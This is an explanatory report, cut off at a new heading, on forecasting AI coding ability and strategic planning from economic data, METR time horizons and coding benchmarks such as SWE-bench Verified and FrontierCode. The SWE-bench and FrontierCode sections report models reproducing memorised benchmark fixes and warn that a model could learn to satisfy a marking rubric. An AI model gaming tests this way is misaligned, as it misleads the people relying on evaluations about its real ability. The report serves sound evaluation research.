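# Forecasting AI Coding and Strategic Planning from Economic and Task-Based Measures

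## What is being forecast, and what counts as evidence?

Forecasting AI progress from economic and task-based measures means estimating how fast AI models are improving at useful work and how that will affect output and jobs. AI researchers, economists and investors make such forecasts. Their evidence includes timed tasks, simulated businesses, experiments with AI tools, surveys of firms, official statistics and share prices. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI models that take many steps to finish a task and use tools along the way, for example to run code.

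Economic and task-based measures suit coding much better than strategic planning. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note for the US Federal Reserve, points out that AI developers are automating software engineering first, so economic effects should show up there earliest. Strategic planning is the work of people who run firms and other large organisations, and its mistakes can take years to come to light.

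### Coding and planning

Software engineering is the work of specifying, writing, reviewing, testing, releasing and maintaining code. The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, a standard guide to the profession, divides the field into 18 areas of knowledge, and writing code falls mainly under one of them.

A claim that AI "can code" may refer to a small part of software work or to most of it. For example, when a pharmacy wants customers to reorder prescriptions by phone, someone has to find out what the pharmacy needs, including whether a customer can order twice in one week and what happens when a prescription has expired. Engineers then design and write the feature, a colleague reads the code, the team tests and releases it, and someone fixes whatever breaks. The IEEE Computer Society warns that requirements are often incomplete or ambiguous. One requirement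 usually leads to many design decisions, and each of those to many decisions in the code, so an early misunderstanding affects many later decisions. AI tools can help at every stage. *SDAD* (2026), a proposal for organising software work around agents, covers tasks from generating test cases to sorting fault reports after release.

Strategic planning means choosing goals and committing limited resources over a long period, under uncertainty and often against rivals. For a company, it means deciding which market opportunities to pursue over the next three to five years, and how (Business Development Bank of Canada, *Strategic planning*). For example, the owner of a busy bakery with savings for one large project might open a second shop or buy ovens to supply supermarkets. The better choice depends on rents, staff, and what a rival bakery does next. Once the owner chooses, nobody can observe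 how the other project would have turned out.

### Why quick checks matter

An engineer can write a set of tests for the pharmacy's software once. The tests check that a customer with an expired prescription gets a refusal and a customer with a valid one gets a confirmation. A computer then runs them on any proposed code in seconds. Researchers can use the same tests to score a thousand attempts by a dozen models, and developers can use them to train the next model.

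The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Code with a good set of tests has most of them. Wei's counterexample is a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to verify.

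The bakery plan resembles the diet. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built a scale that helps show where the difficulty lies. They had AI models rate thousands of work tasks, from one to ten on each of eight features, for how easily a developer could set up reinforcement learning for them. The verification scale runs from code that compiles to professional judgement that experts dispute. Tasks score lowest on simulation when they need live markets or real people with something at stake, and lowest on feedback when signals come rarely and late and nobody can tell which step produced the result. A plan for a second shop would score low on all three. The same task can also differ between jobs. Drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary but can be high-stakes work for a chief executive.

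Luck makes planning even harder to measure. Suppose that good plans for a second bakery succeed 60 per cent of the time and mediocre plans 50 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to watch nearly 400 openings based on each kind of plan to tell the two apart reliably, whereas a coding test with 400 tasks might take an afternoon.

Wei's rule is a rule of thumb with less support than it appears to have. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-verify tasks. Ease of verification also doesn't cleanly separate coding from strategic planning. It takes about two years to find out whether a program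 will be easy to change in two years, while chess involves planning against a rival and gives a clear result the same day.

### From ability to national output

A model that does either kind of work well does not change the economy by itself. Economic gains depend on a series of steps: a model can do a task, people adopt it, workers get faster, firms produce more, and national productivity rises. Any step can fail, and each has its own measures. Soto and colleagues sort public indicators in roughly this order, which economists associate with technologies used across the economy, such as electricity.

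Tests of AI models measure ability. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Test tasks may be tidier than real ones, so a good score can overstate what the model would do in an office.

Whether a firm adopts a model depends on cost, access and demand for the work, as well as the model's ability. The firm pays once to connect the model to its own systems and retrain its staff, and again each time the model runs. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, states that "capability does not imply adoption". The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but a yes reveals little about how much they use it. A company where one clerk tried a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around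 agents.

The next link is speed, which researchers measure by comparing people who have an AI tool with people who do not. The difference is called uplift, and it can shrink or vanish if workers spend the time they save checking and repairing the model's output.

Faster workers do not always make a firm more productive. Soto and colleagues note that a 10 per cent improvement on one task may not bring the company a proportional gain if the bottleneck is elsewhere. In software, code that is written faster may just wait longer for review. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of production that carries over to the next, and researchers look for it in records of finished products and in company accounts.

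The last part of the chain is the national economy, where a large gain in a small industry barely changes the total. National statistics can also miss real gains. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so when AI makes a service cheaper, the falling price can distort the recorded output. Employment data belong alongside national output data because firms may use a gain to produce more, hire less, or both.

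Economic conditions also sometimes drive AI adoption. Lee notes that labour shortages and rising wages can push firms to invest in AI, and that firms adopt it first where they expect the best returns. So if firms that use AI grow faster than firms that don't, AI may be only part of the reason.

### Productivity and exposure

Productivity compares what people produce with what they use to produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines its two main versions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers become more skilled or when each of them has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means things like buildings, machines and software. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction:

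TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The capital and labour shares are the portions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose output grows by 5 per cent in a year, hours by 1 per cent and capital by 6 per cent, with a capital share of 0.4, a labour share of 0.6 and no change in workers' skills. Labour productivity grows by about 4 per cent, which is 5 minus 1. TFP grows by 5 − (0.4 × 6) − (0.6 × 1) = 2 per cent. Capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked, contributes the other 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 2 points of labour productivity growth.

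The distinction matters for AI because the technology needs so much equipment. A country that buys many servers can raise its labour productivity through capital deepening alone. TFP growth is better evidence that the country is producing more from the same labour and capital. But TFP growth is measured as the output growth left over after accounting for those inputs, so better management or larger-scale production also raises it.

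Researchers estimate a job's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up, from descriptions of its tasks. The best-known method comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Their raters judged whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The possible answers were "no", "yes, with the model alone" and "yes, but only with extra software built on top of the model". A job with ten equally important tasks might have three in the "no" group, three that need only the model and four that need extra software. Its exposure would be 0.3 if the tasks that need extra software are left out, 0.7 if they count in full, and 0.5 if each counts as half a task.

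Those exposure figures measure whether AI could technically do the work, not the chance that the job will disappear. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists limited access, integration costs and low demand as reasons why people may keep doing a suitable task without AI. The method also treats a job as a list of separate tasks. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out judgement, trust and knowledge that workers cannot put into words, and they call the scores "signals, not forecasts". The method probably misses more of planning than of coding.

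### Early signs, late signs and backtests

A leading indicator moves before the change being forecast, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Data-centre construction leads demand for computing, because builders put up the shell before anyone installs the servers. National productivity is a lagging indicator. Soto and colleagues note that, with past technologies of this breadth, measured gains came years after the investment. Both kinds of indicator can mislead, because builders may be preparing for customers who never come, and productivity would look flat in the early years whether or not gains were coming.

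Waiting for the late signs takes too long, so forecasters also backtest their methods. They fit a method to data up to a past date and compare its predictions with what followed. To test a method for predicting firms' use of AI, for example, they might fit it to survey results up to December 2024 and compare its predictions for 2025 and 2026 with the actual figures.

The comparison is fair only if the method uses no information from those later years, and such information leaks in easily. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how to validate AI benchmarks, guards against a similar leak by re-estimating the statistical model each time without the scores it has to predict. A subtler risk in a historical backtest is that a forecaster who already knows how 2025 turned out may choose a method that happens to suit it. Statistical agencies also revise old figures, so the 2024 data a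 researcher downloads today may differ from what was available at the time.

Lee recommends scoring forecasts repeatedly and over several time horizons, with rules that penalise false confidence. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. A good record still provides limited reassurance when the technology is changing, because a method can do well in ordinary years and fail in the first unusual one.

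### Three questions to ask of any measure

AI benchmarks measure abstract qualities such as coding skill indirectly, through tasks that somebody chose, whereas a ruler measures length directly (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "construct validity" from psychological testing to describe whether a score supports claims about the quality itself. A forecaster can assess construct validity by asking whether the measure captures the skill it names, agrees with other current evidence, and predicts later outcomes.

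In a hypothetical test called BugFix-100, an AI agent receives 100 bug reports from popular open-source programs, each with the program's code. A fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent cannot see. An agent that fixes 80 of the bugs scores 80 per cent, and its developer announces that it is good at software engineering.

BugFix-100 measures only part of that skill. Every task starts from a clear report, so the agent doesn't have to find out what a customer wants, design anything new or decide whether a program is ready for release. The faults come from whichever programs were easiest to collect, and some of the repairs may have been online when the developer trained the model, so the agent could be reproducing them from its training data. An agent might also find the right repair but lose the point for submitting it in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues advise test makers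 to define the skill precisely, choose tasks that represent all of it, and keep unrelated demands from affecting the score. The makers of BugFix-100 could follow this advice, or they could claim only that it tests the repair of reported faults.

The makers of BugFix-100 might check whether it ranks models in the same order as a rival coding test, a check of what psychologists call convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that such agreement proves little because few benchmarks have passed a proper check of their own, so the rival may be wrong too. Two tests can also agree because they share a format. The makers could also check discriminant validity, which is whether BugFix-100 agrees less closely with tests of other things. If a history quiz ranks the models in the same order, BugFix-100 may be measuring little more than which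 models are newest and best overall. It would be more convincing to compare the scores with a different type of evidence, such as the verdicts of experienced engineers who read the repairs without knowing which agent wrote them.

A forecaster needs predictive validity most. To check it, the makers of BugFix-100 could score ten agents in January, let companies use them, and count in December how much of each agent's code was still running without serious faults. They must not use the December figures to build the test. BugFix-100 should also predict those figures better than a simple method, such as guessing from each model's release date. Zhu stresses that a test can do well on this check and badly on checks of what it measures, or the reverse. BugFix-100 might predict December's results well because good models tend to be good at everything, even though it covers a fraction of the job. A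 forecaster could still use it, but only while skill at fixing small faults goes along with skill at the rest of the job. That link may weaken once developers start training their models to fix small faults.

The same questions apply to a test of planning, where the last one is the main difficulty. If an agent had drawn up the bakery's plan in January, December would be far too early to judge it. By the time the second shop had clearly succeeded or failed, the agent's developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

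## How is coding ability turned into a trend that can be extended?

A percentage score is a poor basis for a long-range forecast. An agent that passes 80 per cent of a coding test can gain at most another 20 points, and when researchers move to a harder test, they start again on a new scale. The time horizon instead expresses ability as a length of human work, which in principle has no upper limit. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method to track how well AI models do software and research tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version.

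### From test results to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. In one of the shortest, people take about three seconds to identify which of four files contains a list of commands for the computer. In a 56-minute task, an engineer works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

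METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but had to use researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

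AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level that people reached.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

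p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to use when written as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A horizon of two hours with β = 1 fits these results exactly. On a half-hour task the odds of success are 2 / 0.5, or four to one, which is an 80 per cent chance. On an eight-hour task they are one to four, which is 20 per cent.

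The agent's 80 per cent horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In general it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve brings the 50 and 80 per cent horizons closer together. With β = 2, the agent's 80 per cent horizon would be one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

### What the horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. The agent's working time is not part of the calculation. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

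A company also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. The agent fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, and METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, so every model's 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

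The success rate is also an average over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less often than it would if every attempt had an even chance of success.

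The people in the comparison are new to the work. METR likens them to a new employee or freelancer who has the instructions but doesn't know the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes.

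The figures also apply only to the kinds of task that METR tests, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. The scale doesn't measure a model's ability at strategic planning, because the suite has no tasks in which an agent commits a firm's money and waits years for the result.

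### From horizons to a doubling time

METR next plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The equation of the line is:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope, b. The two ends of the line are enough for a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years, about one every six months. Kwa and colleagues' fitted line, which also uses the models in between, has a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They found almost the same doubling time, 204 days,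 for the 80 per cent horizon.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, because most of the errors affect all the models. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, every horizon would be too long. Doubling every horizon raises the line on a log scale without changing its slope.

An error that changes with task length does alter the slope. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source programs, using engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take a person. The horizon on those tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The engineers had underestimated the time for the easiest repairs the most. Older models could do little beyond those repairs, so they appeared weaker than they were, and growth appeared faster.

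The method does not assume exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the straight line is a pattern in the results. METR also tried a constant yearly increase and a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but both fitted the models up to March 2025 less well than an exponential.

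### How the trend changed with the tasks

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks in the original suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days only because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old task suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The two calculations covered mostly the same models, so the drop does not mean that AI progress had sped up between them. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the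 added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the larger suite as nearly saturated too, meaning that the top models failed too few tasks for the results to distinguish them. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well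 as open-ended tasks, on some of which models fell short. It also reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### Extending the line by a year

Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January suite. A forecaster can extend it with one formula:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

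At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon doubles 1.86 times in a year and grows by a factor of 3.6, to about 19 hours. At 131 days, it doubles 2.79 times and reaches about 37 hours. The table also includes the 89-day doubling time for comparison. Its last column repeats each calculation from the two ends of the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5, 170 and 729 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Forecast for November 2026 | Range from the starting interval |
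|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 92 hours | 49 to 209 hours |

All three forecasts are above 16 hours, so the January suite can't test them reliably, and a forecaster has to use METR's harder tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model released in November 2026 had a horizon of 30 hours on those tasks. Only the 89-day trend would look clearly too fast. The forecaster couldn't tell which of the first two forecasts was better, because 30 hours falls between them and inside both ranges. The 131-day doubling time is also uncertain, and its interval of 107 to 161 days is enough to spread the forecast from 26 to 57 hours.

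Even that conclusion would depend on comparing two different suites. A rise from 320 minutes to 30 hours in a year is 5.6-fold and implies a doubling time of about 147 days. But the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same human length. If Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks were only three hours, the real rise would be tenfold and the doubling time about 110 days. To score the January forecasts fairly, a forecaster would need horizons for Opus 4.5 and its successors on the same set of tasks.

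The choice of doubling time matters more the further the trend is extended. Kwa and colleagues extended theirs to a horizon of one working month, which they counted as 167 hours, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, which would have to double about five times to reach that length. That would take until about February 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, and until the summer of 2028 if each took 196 days.

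Growth may also become faster than exponential. Kwa notes an argument that it eventually must, because an AI that could do any human task would have an infinite horizon. But there is little evidence on how quickly this would happen. In one well-known forecasting model, Kwa writes, changing the assumption about how quickly it happens can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

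### How firm are the readings?

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws thousands of random samples from the tasks in the suite, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and calculates the horizon for each sample. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa writes of having "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

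The intervals around horizon estimates widen as models fail fewer of the available tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, four of them reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, and no task longer than 30 hours, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls below half.

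The choice of curve also strongly affects the estimated horizon, and sometimes makes it fall when a model's results improve. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve much shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50 per cent towards longer tasks. Removing those failures reversed this effect, and also nearly doubled the model's 80 per cent horizon, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent.

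The human times are also uncertain, especially for the long tasks that matter most in measuring current models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, and the other 26 had estimates. Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both and calculated that four-fifths of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four hours or 64 hours.

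These errors can inflate models' measured horizons even when they are random. Suppose that many tasks truly take about eight hours and the estimates err at random in both directions. The tasks listed at 20 hours will then mostly be ones whose estimates were too high, so models that solve them get credit for longer tasks than they have done. Barry's attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by roughly 30 per cent, but the evidence was weak enough that the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60 per cent.

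Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. About 15 per cent of the January suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. It is more likely that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of work than that it had seen the answers, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. The original suite was smaller, and *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, counts only 14 tasks in it between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

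The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons to assumptions about how long tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, treating human times as uncertain rather than fixed. One version also counted failed human attempts, on the reasoning that someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes longer than that. This raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR leaves failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In another version, a systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

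The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than measured, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

### Can the scale go on?

Each doubling of a model's time horizon takes up the same height on METR's plot, but the doublings may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in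 the two-to-30-minute range, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability by which tasks it solved and how hard those tasks were for all the models, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. This is good evidence that the plot tracks a real rise in ability at this kind of work, though the labels in minutes and hours are less certain.

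This finding matters for extending the trend line because nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply after a small improvement in the models. If they are much harder, horizons will stall even as models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

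Finding out requires long tasks with reliable human completion times. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, which is longer than all the attempts for METR's original suite took.

Very long tasks may also be the wrong thing to measure. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that much long work can be partly divided in the same way. Finding a single bug in a program is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a month of work on an online shop splits fairly naturally into parts such as the checkout and the stock system. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might divide much larger projects among the others, and a limit on the length of any one task would matter less. Cotra doubts that this would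 work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring such projects by how many days a large team would need, instead of how many hours one person would need.

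## Do good test scores mean that AI can do paid work?

METR's time horizon counts a task as done when the result passes an automated check. An employer or client may want more, such as code that colleagues can maintain or a video with no missing scenes. Some researchers therefore show an agent's work to the people who would have to accept it. Others give agents jobs that somebody has already paid a person to do.

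### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each task began as an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. It gets credit only if the new code passes every test in two groups of automated tests that the agent can't see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the agent hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

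The benchmark was an attempt to correct the original SWE-bench, from 2023, which had vague task descriptions and tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. AI developers then widely used the new version to announce progress in coding.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the cleaned-up version had also stopped being a useful test of the best models. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

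The tests often required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, they call a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests checked behavior that the description left out. One description covers a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but the tests for that task also cover two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

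About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. An agent that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84 per cent, only three points above the record. A forecaster who extended the trend of six points every six months would soon have predicted scores that an agent could hardly reach by skill alone.

Some models could also draw on information that the task didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details of a later version of the software, including the new option that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the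 task's ID.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise in the record over six months. Memory could therefore have caused the whole rise, though this doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of memorised answers. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

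### What maintainers made of the fixes

Even a fair test leaves out much of what a software project needs. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adding it to the project's official code.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

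Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of those, and METR treats that rate as a score of 100 per cent. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's fixes, the model scores 34 / 68 = 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points. Even when METR counted a fix as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, the scores were only about half as high as on the tests.

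Some of the rejected fixes were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program, or failed to solve the reported problem even though they passed the tests.

In the same review, test scores separated weak models from strong ones, but were a poor guide to which of several strong models a maintainer would prefer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, passed the tests on 30 of 95 tasks. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on 51, and maintainers accepted many more of its fixes. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes, because many of those that now passed were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 passed on 61, but wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models.

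The maintainers' judgments also showed slower progress, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5 points, so there is a fair chance that the difference is noise. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. A forecaster has good reason to assume a lower level of ability than these scores suggest, but much less reason to assume slower progress.

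METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, which is harsher than real life, where a human contributor can revise a rejected change. But the maintainers were also more lenient than usual, excusing missing tests that they would normally expect a contributor to write. The jobs were also small. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines of code on average.

### Building the maintainer into the test

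Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent, has tried to build a benchmark that judges code by a maintainer's standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, and that tests should now measure whether the code is good enough to merge.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an early version of the benchmark, in which an agent worked alone on one issue in a real project. The agent's change had to pass hidden tests, as in SWE-bench Verified, and also satisfy a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that maintainers wrote. The rubric covered whether the change did what it should, left the rest of the program working, was clean, and followed the project's conventions.

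Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it, the highest score in its comparison. A much older model had scored far higher, 80.9 per cent, on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on FrontierCode are lower partly because its marking is stricter and partly because its issues are harder.

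A rubric is still a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. It can't list every reason for rejecting a change, and a model could learn to satisfy the list. Epoch AI's verdict on version 1.1 was "Not enough info". The obvious check would be to repeat METR's exercise by giving high-scoring changes to maintainers who didn't help write the rubric.

### Jobs with a price

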